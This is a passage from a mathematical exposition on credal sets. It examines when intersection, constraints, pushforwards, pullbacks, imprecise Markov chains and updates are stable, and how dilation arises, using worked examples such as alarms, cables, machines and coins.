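Small errors in the two sets can thus make their intersection much too narrow but not much too wide. An intersection that is too narrow is more dangerous for a cautious agent because it gives unwarranted confidence. Approximating each set from outside avoids this error, because the intersection of the approximations contains the true intersection and shrinks to it as the approximations improve.

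### Room around a common member

Intersection is fully continuous when the sets overlap with room to spare. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and *A* and *B* both contain a distribution *P*₀ along with every result of moving up to *r* of its probability between outcomes. For such moves to be possible, *P*₀ must give every outcome a probability of at least *r*. Let *A'* and *B'* be credal sets within ε of *A* and *B* in total variation, with ε smaller than *r*. Then

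$$d_H(A\cap B,\ A'\cap B')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{r}.$$

The proof first shows that *A'* contains every distribution within *r* − ε of *P*₀. Suppose one of these distributions, *Q*, is not in *A'*. Because *A'* is closed and convex, there is a payoff *X*, with lowest value 0 and highest value 1, whose expectation is higher under every member of *A'* than under *Q*. Moving ε of probability in *Q* from an outcome where *X* is 1 to an outcome where *X* is 0 lowers the expectation of *X* by ε. The new distribution is within *r* of *P*₀, so it belongs to *A*. Some member of *A'* is therefore within ε of it, and the expectation of *X* under that member is no higher than under *Q*, which is a contradiction.

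Now take any *P* in *A* ∩ *B* and mix it with a share *w* = ε/*r* of the centre *P*₀. If *Q* is a member of *A'* within ε of *P*, the mixture equals

$$(1-w)P+wP_0=(1-w)\,Q+w\Big[P_0+\tfrac{1-w}{w}(P-Q)\Big].$$

The term in square brackets is at most (1 − *w*)ε/*w* = *r* − ε away from *P*₀, so it belongs to *A'*. The mixture is an average of two members of *A'*, so it also belongs to *A'*, and by the same argument it belongs to *B'*. The mixture is within ε/*r* of *P*, so every member of *A* ∩ *B* is within ε/*r* of a member of *A'* ∩ *B'*. Mixing a member of *A'* ∩ *B'* with *P*₀ proves the other direction.

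Convex analysts have studied this problem at least since Moreau's *Intersection of moving convex sets in a normed space* (1975). *Stability and Error Analysis for Optimization and Generalized Equations* (2019) notes that, for convex sets, an intersection with nonempty interior largely removes the instability. *Stability of a convex feasibility problem* (2018) gives a convergence result that requires only one of the sets to have an interior, as long as that interior contains a member of the other set. The mixing argument adapts to this case. If *A* contains everything within distance *r* of some member of *B*, the constant is 1 + 2/*r* for errors smaller than *r*/2.

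With finitely many outcomes, an even weaker condition is enough for convergence alone. No plane may separate the two sets, including a plane that they touch. Equivalently, the upper expectation of every non-constant payoff over *A* must exceed its lower expectation over *B*. The alarm example fails this condition at *h* = 0, because a bet on a power cut has upper expectation 0 for the electrician and lower expectation 0 for the inspector.

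Two sets with no interior can pass this test. Suppose one informant reports that exactly 30 of the 100 marbles in a bag are red, and another reports that blue and yellow are equally common. Each report corresponds to a line segment across the triangle of distributions, and the segments cross at 0.3 red, 0.35 blue and 0.35 yellow. If either report is slightly wrong, the crossing point moves only slightly.

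Adding a third informant can make the result unstable even if every pair of reports is stable. If the third informant reports exactly 35 blue marbles, all three agree on the same distribution, but if the number is 36, no distribution satisfies all three reports. For several sets, the corresponding condition is that no plane separates any one set from the intersection of the others.

### Constraints with varying coefficients

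A judgement about an expectation confines the agent to one side of a plane, which mathematicians call a half-space. The second version of the paper by Caprio and colleagues includes the remark that intersecting a credal set with half-spaces preserves Hausdorff continuity if their coefficients vary continuously. The alarm supplies a counterexample. Start with the vacuous set on the three causes and impose

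$$p_3+h\,p_2\le 0.$$

The coefficients 0, *h* and 1 vary continuously with *h*. For every positive *h*, the only distribution that satisfies the constraint is the one that makes a leak certain, but at *h* = 0, every distribution that gives a power cut zero probability satisfies it. The remark therefore needs an extra condition, and the later version of the paper leaves the continuity of each update to be checked case by case.

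The usual extra condition, known in optimisation as the Slater condition, is that some member of the set satisfies the constraint strictly. *Lipschitz modulus of linear and convex systems with the Hausdorff metric* (2019) gives a Lipschitz bound for solutions of convex inequalities in general, and this bound is finite when a strict solution exists.

For credal sets, mixing again limits how far the constrained set can move. Suppose the constraint requires a payoff *g* to have expectation at most *c*, and *g* has expectation at most *c* − *m* under some member *P*₀ of the set, with *m* > 0. If every value of *g* changes by at most η, a distribution that satisfied the old constraint violates the new one by at most η. Mixing in a share η/*m* of *P*₀ brings the expectation back to at most *c*, so the constrained set moves by at most η/*m* in total variation.

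No distribution satisfies *p*₃ + *hp*₂ < 0, so the alarm constraint has no margin. Replacing the 0 on the right with a tolerance *s* gives it a margin, because the distribution that gives a leak probability 1 then satisfies the constraint with margin *s*. The lower probability of a leak becomes 1 − *s*/*h*, or 0 if *s* is at least *h*.

| Tolerance *s* | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.001 | *h* = 0.002 | *h* = 0.01 |
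|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With any positive tolerance, the lower probability is a continuous function of *h*. It is still steep where it starts to rise, with a slope of 1/*s*, which equals the bound.

### Widening one of the sets

The same numbers apply to the two reports if the agent widens the electrician's set to include every distribution within *s* of it in total variation. The widened set consists of the distributions in which a power cut has probability at most *s*. The inspector's set consists of those with *p*₃ = *h*(1 − *p*₁), so any distribution in both sets has 1 − *p*₁ at most *s*/*h*.

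This repair works for any two credal sets that have a common member, provided there are finitely many outcomes. Widening one set by *s* gives that member room *s*, and the constant is then at most 1 + 2/*s*. The room may extend beyond the triangle of distributions, but the intersection stays inside the triangle because the other set does.

The agent must choose the tolerance, and a small change in it has a small effect. Galstyan (2022) proves in *About the continuity of one operation with convex compacts* that when a compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space is widened, its intersection with another such set varies continuously with the amount of widening. *Curves in hyperspaces obtained by intersection of $r$-neighborhoods with a fixed subset* (2025) shows that for convex sets in normed spaces, the intersection is Lipschitz in the amount of widening over any closed range of amounts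 above the gap between the sets.

Close to the gap, the intersection can grow very fast. For example, when an expanding disc first reaches a straight line, the length of line inside it grows like the square root of the extra radius. The rate also depends on the sets. For the alarm with *h* = 0.001, raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.0005 lowers the probability of a leak from 1 to 0.5.

The agent loses information by widening. At *s* = 0.001 and *h* = 0.001, the combined reports no longer imply anything about leaks. If the electrician meant only that power cuts are very rare, the agent loses nothing that the evidence supported. But if the alarm runs on a battery and a power cut cannot set it off, the probability is 0, and widening discards a valid inference if the inspector's fraction is also reliable.

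### When the sets have no common member

If the intersection is empty, the agent needs to know why the informants contradict each other. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) lists two possible explanations: a source is unreliable, or the sources describe different things. The electrician might be wrong about power cuts, for instance, or the inspector's figures might come from a different building.

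The size of the gap between the sets can help the agent tell a contradiction from a rounding error. If the gap is 0.05 in total variation and each set is accurate to within 0.01, corrections of that size can't make them meet, so at least one of the assumptions is false. If the gap is 0.005, measurement error could explain it, and widening the sets slightly is reasonable.

Caprio and colleagues avoid empty intersections by considering only credal sets that all contain a fixed nonempty set. Intersection can still be discontinuous under this restriction, because the alarm example satisfies it. Both sets in that example contain certainty of a leak for every *h*.

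In the theory of belief functions, each source distributes support over sets of outcomes. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their support, dropping the incompatible combinations and scaling up the rest to a total of 1. In an example from *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, one expert gives outcome *a* support 0.9 and outcome *c* support 0.1, while another gives *b* support 0.9 and *c* support 0.1. The incompatible combinations have a total weight of 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is all on *c*. Scaling it up to 1 makes *c* certain, although both experts consider it improbable.

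That weight is an imperfect measure of conflict, because it is usually positive even when the sources agree completely. If both experts had given *a* support 0.9 and *c* support 0.1, the weight would have been 0.18. Intersecting a credal set with itself, by contrast, leaves the set unchanged.

### Sets closed under removing probability

Infra-Bayesian models include a kind of set that allows degrees of contradiction. Each member of such a set assigns weights to the outcomes, and these weights may total less than 1. The set is *downward closed*, meaning that lowering any of a member's weights gives another member. In infra-Bayesian logic, such sets serve as predicates, with intersection as "and" and the convex hull of the union as "or".

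The agent evaluates an option by its worst expected loss over the set, where losses are never negative. Missing probability therefore counts as probability of no loss. Making an ordinary credal set downward closed doesn't change any worst expected loss, because lowering a weight can't increase the expected loss.

With finitely many outcomes, the intersection of these sets varies continuously with the sets. Suppose *p* belongs to both *A* and *B*, and the nearby sets *A'* and *B'* contain weightings *a* and *b* that differ from *p* by at most ε on each outcome. Let *m* give each outcome the smaller of the weights that *a* and *b* give it. Then *m* belongs to *A'* because it is nowhere above *a*, and to *B'* because it is nowhere above *b*. It also differs from *p* by at most ε on each outcome. The same argument works with *A* and *B* exchanged for *A'* and *B'*. Intersection therefore has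 a Lipschitz constant of 1 if distance is the largest difference on any outcome, and at most 2 if distance is the sum of the differences. The sets don't need to be convex or have an interior.

In the alarm example, the electrician's set now includes every weighting with no weight on a power cut. The inspector's set includes the weighting with 1 − *h* on a faulty sensor and *h* on a power cut, so it also includes the weighting with 1 − *h* on a faulty sensor and nothing elsewhere, which belongs to both sets. If the agent loses 1 when the cause is not a leak, the worst expected loss is 1 − *h*. As *h* approaches 0, this loss approaches 1, which is its value at *h* = 0. With ordinary credal sets, it would jump from 0 to 1 when *h* reaches 0.

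When two reports contradict each other, the largest weighting common to both has a total below 1. For example, if one informant gives heads probability 0.7 and another gives it 0.6, that weighting puts 0.6 on heads and 0.3 on tails. The total is 0.9, and the missing 0.1 is the total variation distance between the reports. If the informants are certain of opposite results, only the zero weighting remains, so the agent expects no loss whatever it does, much as anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic.

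Treating missing probability as good news can lead to bad bets when the informants disagree. In the coin example, the worst expected loss is 0.3 for an option that loses 1 on tails and 0.6 for an option that loses 1 on heads. These losses would make a bet that pays 1 on heads worth 0.7 and a bet that pays 1 on tails worth 0.4. An agent who paid these prices would spend 1.1 on two bets that together always return 1.

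### Infinitely many outcomes

On a continuous scale, taking the smaller of two weights no longer helps. Suppose two instruments place a fault on a one-kilometre cable at 0.499 km and 0.501 km. The two distributions are only 0.002 apart in the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, but they have no point in common, so their only common weighting is zero. This is true however close the readings are, unless they coincide, in which case the intersection suddenly contains a distribution that is certain of the location. There is no jump in total variation, but only because any two different readings are as far apart as possible in that distance.

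Extra room doesn't make intersection continuous for ordinary credal sets either. Suppose one set contains every distribution on the points 0, 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on up to 1, and another contains every distribution on the midpoints between neighbouring grid points. In the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, each set is within 1/(2*n*) of the vacuous set, which contains every distribution on [0, 1] and so has as much room as possible. Yet the two sets have no common member for any *n*. Two laboratories that round the same quantity to different grids would produce such sets.

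Restricting a model to finitely many outcomes may not avoid the problem. Infra-Bayesian logic also allows predicates about predicates, and even a set of two outcomes has infinitely many predicates.

One repair allows probability to move as well as disappear, at a price. Let θ and φ be two weightings, and write θ(*g*) for the sum, or integral, of *g* weighted by θ. Define θ ⪯ φ to mean that

$$\theta(1+f)\le\varphi(1+f)$$

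for every nonnegative *f* that never differs between two outcomes by more than the distance between them. A widened set must contain every θ that lies below one of its members in this ordering.

All the probability can move from one point to another at distance *d* if the weight falls to 1/(1 + *d*). Both cable readings are 0.001 km from their midpoint at 0.5 km, so both widened sets contain a weight of 1/1.001, or about 0.999, at that point. This weight approaches 1 as the readings approach each other, and the jump disappears.

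This works for any two widened sets on a compact outcome space. Given a common member of the original pair, we can take a nearby weighting from each of the perturbed sets, average the two, and scale the average down slightly. If the weightings are *e* apart, their total weights add up to *t*, and no two outcomes are more than *D* apart, then removing a share (2 + *D*)*e*/*t* is enough to ensure, by the ordering, that the result is in both sets. When that share exceeds 1, the zero weighting is close enough. The construction also shows that the Lipschitz constant is at most 3 + *D*.

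An example with two outcomes at distance 1 shows that the constant cannot be reduced to 1. Both sets start as the widened set generated by a weight of 1/2 on each outcome. The first set then changes to the widened set generated by a weight of 1/2 on the first outcome alone, and the second set to the one generated by a weight of 1/2 on the second outcome alone. Each set moves by 1/2. The intersection originally contains a weighting with total 1, but afterwards no total exceeds 1/3, so the intersection moves by 2/3, which is 4/3 times as far as each input.

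A constant above 1 is a problem for a logic because a long expression applies many operations in turn and their constants multiply together, as they do over a series of observations.

The repaired sets also depend on the unit of measurement. If the engineers record the cable in metres, each reading is 1 from the midpoint instead of 0.001, and the weight that survives there is 1/2 instead of 0.999. One can compensate by replacing the 1 in the ordering with another positive constant *c*, so that moving probability a distance *d* leaves a fraction *c*/(*c* + *d*). A smaller *c* gives sharper sets but makes intersection less stable. In the example with two outcomes, the magnification is 1 + 1/(2*c* + 1), which approaches 2 as *c* goes to 0 and 1 as *c* grows.

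Widening also limits the losses that the agent can evaluate correctly. It leaves the worst expected loss of a single set unchanged if the loss has the form 1 + *f*, with *f* as in the ordering, such as a repair bill of 1 plus the distance between the fault and the place where the crew digs. But it can change the worst expected loss if the loss jumps at a boundary. Suppose the cable's owner pays 1 if the fault lies at or below 0.5 km and nothing otherwise. If an instrument places the fault at exactly 0.501 km, the owner pays nothing, but the widened set has a worst expected loss of about 0.999.

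## Carrying a set through a function or a transition model

An engineer with a credal set for the size of a leak may also want one for the cost of the lost water, or for the size of the leak tomorrow. The set for the cost is a pushforward through the function that maps leak size to cost. The set for tomorrow's leak comes from a *transition model*, which gives a distribution over tomorrow's outcomes for each outcome today. Neither calculation can turn a small difference in total variation into a large one, as conditioning and intersection can.

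For a function *f* and any event *A* about its outputs,

$$|P(f^{-1}(A))-Q(f^{-1}(A))|\le d_{TV}(P,Q),$$

because *f*⁻¹(*A*) is itself an event and the total variation distance is the largest difference over all events. With a transition model, the new probability of *A* is the expectation of a payoff that equals, at each outcome *x*, the probability of moving from *x* into *A*. This payoff lies between 0 and 1, so its expectations under *P* and *Q* differ by at most the total variation distance.

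The same bound holds for credal sets, since it applies to each member and its nearest counterpart in the other set. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 for any credal sets. If the engineer is unsure which of several functions or transition models is right, they can push the set through each and take the convex hull of the results. The constant is still at most 1, because the hull moves no farther than the sets it combines.

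### Steep functions and thresholds

How much the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance can grow also depends on how steep the function is. If *f* never puts two outcomes more than *K* times as far apart as they were, and a payoff *g* on the outputs changes no faster than distance, then *g*(*f*(*x*)) changes at most *K* times as fast as distance on the inputs. The pushforward therefore multiplies the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance by at most *K*, or by at most 1 if *K* is smaller than 1. If water costs 3 dollars a litre, two credal sets for the leak that are 0.001 apart give credal sets for the cost that are at most 0.003 apart.

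Some continuous functions have no such *K*. The width of a square hole is the square root of its area, so certainty of area 0 and certainty of area 0.0001 become certainty of widths 0 and 0.01, which are a hundred times as far apart. With an area of 0.000001, the factor is a thousand. The pushforward is still continuous if the outcomes form a compact space, such as the areas from 0 to 1. The payoff *g*(*f*(*x*)) is continuous whenever *g* is, so the pushforwards of a weakly convergent sequence also converge. The set of distributions on a compact space is also compact, so one δ works for all of them, and hence for credal sets.

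This argument fails when the function has a threshold. Suppose an alarm sounds if and only if the leak is at least 1 litre an hour. If the engineer is certain that the leak is 1 − 1/*n*, the alarm has probability 0 for every *n*. If the engineer is certain that the leak is exactly 1, the limit of these values, the alarm has probability 1. The inputs converge weakly, but the outputs stay as far as possible from the output at the limit. This is not a discontinuity in total variation, because the inputs also stay at distance 1 from their limit.

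The remedies for conditioning on a sharp event also work here. On a compact space, the pushforward is continuous at a credal set if every member gives the threshold itself probability zero, or if the probability that the alarm sounds rises gradually with the size of the leak.

### Going backwards

A pullback maps a set of distributions on the outputs to the set of all compatible distributions on the inputs. Suppose water in a pipe can flow in either direction at a rate *x* between −1 and 1. A meter shows the rate when the water flows forwards and 0 otherwise, so its reading is *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*).

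If the reading is certainly 1/*n*, the only compatible distribution is certainty that the flow is 1/*n*. If the reading is certainly 0, every distribution on the interval from −1 to 0 is compatible, including certainty of a flow of −1. The two sets of readings are 1/*n* apart in the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, but their pullbacks are 1 + 1/*n* apart, because the number of inputs that share an output can change abruptly.

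For a continuous function on a compact space, the pullback is upper semicontinuous. If compatible input distributions converge, their pushforwards converge too, so the limit is compatible with the limiting set of outputs. As with intersection, the risk is that the result will be much too narrow.

Some pullbacks cannot cause a discontinuity. With finitely many outcomes and a function that can produce every output, a pullback preserves total variation distance exactly, because any shift of probability between two outputs can be matched by moving the same amount between inputs that produce them. Adding an unobserved variable cannot cause a discontinuity either. If the engineer has a credal set for the size of a leak and wants every compatible joint distribution of size and location, any movement of probability between sizes can be made with the locations held fixed, so the Wasserstein-1 distance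 does not increase.

Discontinuity returns, even with finitely many outcomes, when the function cannot produce some of the outputs. In the alarm example, let *f* map the two causes "leak" and "faulty sensor" into the longer list that also contains "power cut". Pulling the inspector's set back along *f* keeps only the distributions that give a power cut probability zero. This intersects the inspector's set with the electrician's set, and the result jumps when the inspector's fraction *h* reaches 0.

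Such a pullback occurs in a *partially observed process*, where a hidden state changes over time and the agent sees only a signal. In infra-Bayesian logic, the simplest way to update on a signal has two steps. The agent pulls the set of predictions back to the states that could have produced the signal, then pushes the result forward into the full list of states. The second step only relabels the states, so any discontinuity must come from the first. The alarm example shows that the first step can be discontinuous for ordinary credal sets. For downward-closed sets on finitely many states, it is continuous because it only deletes the weight on the excluded states. If the agent then divides by the total remaining weight, the update becomes conditioning, which is unstable when that total can be close to zero.

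On a continuous scale, if sets are widened to make intersection continuous, the pullback of a widened set may need widening again, and the result can then depend on how one describes the function. Suppose one function halves a number between 0 and 1 and a second doubles the result, with a cap at 1, so applying both in that order returns the original number. The widened set generated by certainty of 0 allows a weight of at most 0.6 at the point 2/3. After this set is pulled back through the doubling function and widened again, it allows a weight of 0.75 at 1/3. Pulling back through the halving function then carries that weight to 2/3, where the original set allowed only 0.6.

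### Errors over many steps

An *imprecise Markov chain* moves among finitely many states. It has a credal set for the initial state and, for each state, a credal set for the next one. The credal set after several steps can have a complicated shape even when the original bounds are simple. De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour*, avoid constructing it by working backwards with expectations. For a payoff *X* that depends on the final state, they find its highest expected value from each state one step before the end. They treat these values as a new payoff and repeat until they reach the start. If $\overline{T}$ stands for one such backward step, the upper expectation after *n* steps is

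$$\overline{E}_n(X)=\overline{E}_0(\overline{T}^{\,n}X).$$

A backward step turns a payoff between 0 and 1 into another payoff between 0 and 1, so imprecise transitions cannot increase the total variation distance between two starting sets either.

Transition models usually reduce the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a working machine breaks down by the next day with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and a broken one stays broken with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. If the probability that the machine is broken today lies between *l* and *u*, tomorrow's lies between 0.1 + 0.4*l* and 0.2 + 0.4*u*. The table compares an agent who knows that the machine works on day 0 with one who knows nothing about its state that day.

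| Day | Probability broken, first agent | Probability broken, second agent | Distance between the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.156 to 0.312 | 0.156 to 0.376 | 0.064 |
| Limit | 0.167 to 0.333 | 0.167 to 0.333 | 0 |

The factor of 0.4 is the distance between the credal set for tomorrow given a working machine and the one given a broken machine. The largest such distance over all pairs of current states is the chain's *weak coefficient of ergodicity*, ρ. If ρ is below 1, the chain is a *contraction*, meaning that each step multiplies the distance between two sets by at most ρ. De Cooman and colleagues prove that under fairly weak conditions, the credal set converges to the same invariant set wherever it starts.

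The transition model may also contain errors. Škulj (2016), in *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*, compares two chains whose credal sets for the next state are at most *D* apart, whatever the current state. At each step, the distance carried over from earlier shrinks by the factor ρ, and the difference between the transition models adds at most *D*. If the initial sets are *e*₀ apart, the distance after *n* steps is therefore at most

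$$\rho^n e_0+D\,\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho},$$

which tends to *D*/(1 − ρ). Raising both upper bounds for the machine by 0.01, to 0.21 and 0.61, raises the long-run upper probability from 0.333 to 0.35. The increase of 0.0167 equals 0.01/0.6, so the bound is exact here.

The bound is often looser. In an example with three states, Škulj compares transition models that are 0.05 apart. One has ρ = 0.6, which bounds the long-run distance by 0.125. The distance calculated from the probabilities of single states is 0.047. The true distance may be larger, because those probabilities do not describe the sets completely.

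The quantity *D* measures the distance between credal sets, and this distance can exceed the error in the numbers that an analyst writes down. In another of Škulj's examples, the second of three states has probability at least 0.3, and its probability plus a tenth of the first state's is at most 0.305. The first state can then have probability at most 0.05. Raising the bound from 0.305 to 0.306 raises this maximum to 0.06, which is ten times the change in the bound.

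If ρ is 1, errors need not shrink, but they grow at most linearly, to *e*₀ + *nD*. This bound grows much more slowly than the bound for a sequence of conditionings, whose constants multiply. If an agent alternates transitions with conditioning on observations, and every observation has lower probability at least β, an error *e* becomes at most (ρ*e* + *D*)/β after one transition and one observation. For the machine, with β = 0.5 and *D* = 0.01, the error never exceeds 0.1 if it starts below that. If β is less than ρ, the bound grows without limit as the steps repeat.

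### A jump in the long run

The long-run result may be discontinuous even when the result after any finite number of steps is continuous. Suppose a machine is working today, and on each later day it changes state with probability *h*, from working to broken or back. The probability that it is broken tends to 1/2 for every positive *h* below 1, but stays at 0 when *h* = 0. With *h* = 0.001, the probability is about 0.09 after 100 days and practically 1/2 after 10,000. An agent can therefore treat a tiny *h* as 0 when planning for 100 days, but not when asking about the indefinite future.

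An analyst can force any chain to contract by mixing a small share ε of the vacuous set into each transition. Škulj shows that this multiplies ρ by 1 − ε. However, it can make the forecast useless. For a machine that never changes state, ε = 0.01 raises the upper probability that it is broken from 0 to 0.63 after 100 days, and closer to 1 as more days pass, while the lower probability stays at 0.

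Contraction removes the influence of the starting set, but not the uncertainty in the transitions. Suppose a switch is on, and at each step it flips with a probability of at least 2/3. The probability that it is on lies between 0 and 1/3 after one step, between 4/9 and 1 after two, and between 0 and 19/27 after three. The width of the interval after *n* steps is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. Since ρ is 2/3, every starting set leads to the same limit, which is the vacuous set.

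Even when ρ is small, the model may allow chains that never forget their starting state. For example, if the next state can have any distribution whatever the current state, ρ is 0 and the credal set settles after one step, but one of the allowed chains never changes state.

### Updates with and without a fixed point

A *fixed point* of an update is a credal set that the update leaves unchanged. Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* that an update has at least one fixed point if it is continuous in the Hausdorff distance, the outcomes form a compact space, and the distance between distributions captures weak convergence.

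Their counterexample shows that a discontinuous update can lack a fixed point. There are two outcomes, so a credal set is an interval of probabilities for one of them. If the upper end is below 0.9, the update raises both ends by 0.1. Otherwise it lowers both by 0.1, stopping the lower end at 0. The update is discontinuous where the upper end reaches 0.9, since 0.899 becomes 0.999 but 0.9 becomes 0.8. Every update moves the upper end by 0.1, so no interval is a fixed point. Starting from 0.2 to 0.3, the interval climbs to 0.8 to 0.9, drops to 0.7 to 0.8, and then alternates between these two forever.

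A continuous update can still have uninformative fixed points. In a later version of the paper, Caprio and colleagues consider Bayesian updating with a continuous likelihood that is positive for every outcome. The vacuous set is a fixed point, and so is certainty of any single outcome, but neither attracts every starting set.

They also show that repeated Bayesian updating lacks the contraction found in many Markov chains. With two outcomes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio. If two agents start with odds of 1 to 1 and 3 to 1, and the evidence favours the first outcome by 2 to 1, they end with odds of 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, so the second agent's odds are still three times the first's. With more outcomes, the corresponding measure is *Hilbert's projective distance*. If *r* is the ratio of one agent's probability for an outcome to the other's, the distance is log(max *r* / min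 *r*), taken over all outcomes. It stays the same when both agents update on the same likelihood, provided that likelihood is positive for every outcome.

### Processes that run continuously

Caprio and colleagues study a family of continuous-time transition models on a compact space. They assume that, for a single λ > 0, the Wasserstein-1 distance between any two starting distributions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ*t*) under every model. They prove that the corresponding Hausdorff distance between credal sets then shrinks at least that fast. There is exactly one invariant credal set, and every starting set approaches it.

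In their two-state example, the first model moves from state 0 to state 1 at rate 1 and back at rate 3, and the second model swaps these rates. If state 1 means a machine is broken, the machine's long-run probability of being broken is 1/4 under the first model and 3/4 under the second. After one unit of time, the distance between any two starting sets has shrunk to at most e⁻⁴, or about 2 per cent, of its original value. The invariant set is the whole interval from 1/4 to 3/4. Switching between the models cannot push the probability permanently outside this interval, because the second model has both the faster breakdowns and the slower repairs.

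The result can be very different if the agent assumes that one unknown model applies forever. Suppose that breakdowns and repairs both occur at rate 1 under light use and at rate 3 under heavy use. Under either pattern alone, the machine's long-run probability of being broken is 1/2. But if the pattern can depend on the machine's state, breakdowns might occur at rate 3 and repairs at rate 1, which raises that probability to 3/4. The opposite arrangement lowers it to 1/4. Allowing switching therefore expands the invariant set from the single value 1/2 to the interval from 1/4 to 3/4.

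Caprio and colleagues allow the model to switch during an update because otherwise updating by one day twice can give a different result from updating by two days at once. The two one-day updates let the model change between the days, whereas the single two-day update does not. Their construction takes the limit as switching times become ever finer, so that both procedures give the same result.

They also give a counterpart to the bound *D*/(1 − ρ). If two families' sets of transition distributions from the same state are at most *cs* apart over any short time *s*, their invariant sets are at most *c*/λ apart, where λ is the larger of their contraction rates. If the faster breakdown rate in their example is 3.1 instead of 3, the bound is 0.1/4 = 0.025, while the upper end of the invariant set rises by about 0.006, from 0.75 to 3.1/4.1.

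Sometimes the update itself changes from step to step. Caprio and colleagues consider updates that never reverse the inclusion of one set in another, acting on credal sets between a fixed smallest set and a fixed largest one. At each step they compute the intersection of all the sets the possible updates could produce, and the convex hull of their union. Repeating these two calculations gives a lower and an upper sequence, and the agent's set stays between them whatever the order of the updates. If both calculations are continuous, the sequences converge. The continuity of the lower calculation needs a separate check because it is an intersection. If the two sequences have the same limit, the agent's set converges to it too. If the limits differ, the agent's set may keep moving between them indefinitely.

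## Dilation: when every possible observation widens the set

A transition model usually brings distributions closer together. An observation can drive them apart, and in some models every possible observation does. Suppose exactly one observation from a list will occur. The list, called a partition, *dilates* an event *A* if for every observation *B* on it

$$\underline{P}(A\mid B)<\underline{P}(A)\le\overline{P}(A)<\overline{P}(A\mid B).$$

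The agent then knows in advance that looking will make the probability of *A* less precise. This cannot happen to an agent with a single distribution, whose upper and lower probabilities are always equal.

### The matching coin

Stewart and Nielsen work through the standard example in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*. An event *G* has probability 0.1 under one distribution and 0.9 under another. Both distributions treat a coin as fair and independent of *G*. Let *A* be the event that either the coin lands heads and *G* happens, or it lands tails and *G* does not. The first distribution gives *A* probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, and the second gives it 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Before the toss, the agent therefore has a precise probability for *A*.

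If the coin lands heads, *A* happens exactly when *G* does, and if it lands tails, *A* happens exactly when *G* does not. In both cases, the probability of *A* now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Adding the weighted averages of the two distributions to make the set convex does not change these bounds.

Dilation can turn a precise probability into a completely imprecise one. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, consider two tosses that each have probability 1/2 of landing heads, with no judgement about how one toss affects the other. Whether the first toss lands heads or tails, the probability of heads on the second then ranges from 0 to 1.

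### What dilation requires

The coin is independent of *G* but not of *A*. Heads lowers the probability of *A* from 0.5 to 0.1 under the first distribution and raises it to 0.9 under the second. Dilation depends on this kind of disagreement about whether an observation makes *A* more or less probable. Wasserman and Seidenfeld review the conditions they published in 1993. If the partition consists of *B* and not-*B*, a convex set can dilate *A* only if some member makes *A* and *B* independent. In the example, that member is the equal-weight average of the two distributions, under which *G* has probability 0.5.

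Dilation is guaranteed if, for every *B* in the partition, *A* and *B* are negatively correlated under some distribution that gives *A* its lowest probability and positively correlated under some distribution that gives *A* its highest. Conditioning the first distribution on *B* takes the probability of *A* below the old lower bound, and conditioning the second takes it above the old upper bound.

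A condition that holds exactly when dilation occurs is harder to find. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed one in *Demystifying Dilation*. It requires *B* to be evidence against *A* under every distribution whose P(*A* | *B*) is close enough to the lowest in the set, and evidence for *A* under every distribution whose P(*A* | *B*) is close enough to the highest. Every case of dilation meets this condition, but in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, Nielsen and Stewart (2021) found a set that meets it without dilating. The set consists of two distributions on four outcomes and the averages of those distributions.

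| Probability of *A* | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Before the observation | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| After *E* | 0.273 | 0.833 |
| After not-*E* | 0.923 | 0.056 |

After *E*, the first distribution gives *A* the lowest probability. *E* is evidence against *A* under that distribution, but it lowers the probability only from 0.625 to 0.273, which is still above the second distribution's original 0.25. The range for *A* therefore moves from 0.25–0.625 to 0.273–0.833, so its lower bound rises. According to Nielsen and Stewart, the faulty proof used distributions whose probability for *A* was close to the new bound before the observation, but it needed distributions whose probability was close to that bound afterward. Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already given an exact condition for two-cell partitions, which is that the dependence must be strong enough to move the probability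 of *A* past the most extreme value in the original set.

### The shape of the set

Dilation is hard to exclude once the agent can toss coins. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that if any event has an imprecise probability strictly between 0 and 1, adding independent coin tosses of suitable bias creates an event that dilates. For example, suppose rain has probability 0.2 to 0.4 and a second, independent event has probability 0.3. The probability that at least one happens is then 0.44 to 0.58. Since 0.5 lies strictly inside this range, the combined event can serve as *G* in a dilation that uses a fair coin.

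Without such additions, the shape of the set matters more than its size. In one model, an analyst has a best guess but lets a fraction ε of the probability follow any distribution. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the best guess makes *A* and *B* independent, each with probability 1/2. The probability of *A* ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 at first, and from 0.409 to 0.591 after the analyst observes either *B* or not-*B*. The range widens because the unrestricted 0.1 can lie entirely inside the observed event, to which the best guess contributes only 0.45. If the analyst instead receives one of 100 signals that are equally likely and independent of *A* under the best guess, the best guess contributes only 0.009 to each signal's probability, and the range after any signal is about 0.04 to 0.96.

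Dependence in a clear direction prevents dilation if it is strong enough relative to ε. For example, if the best guess gives "*A* and *B*" probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, Wasserman and Seidenfeld's formula implies that *A* dilates only when ε exceeds 0.04.

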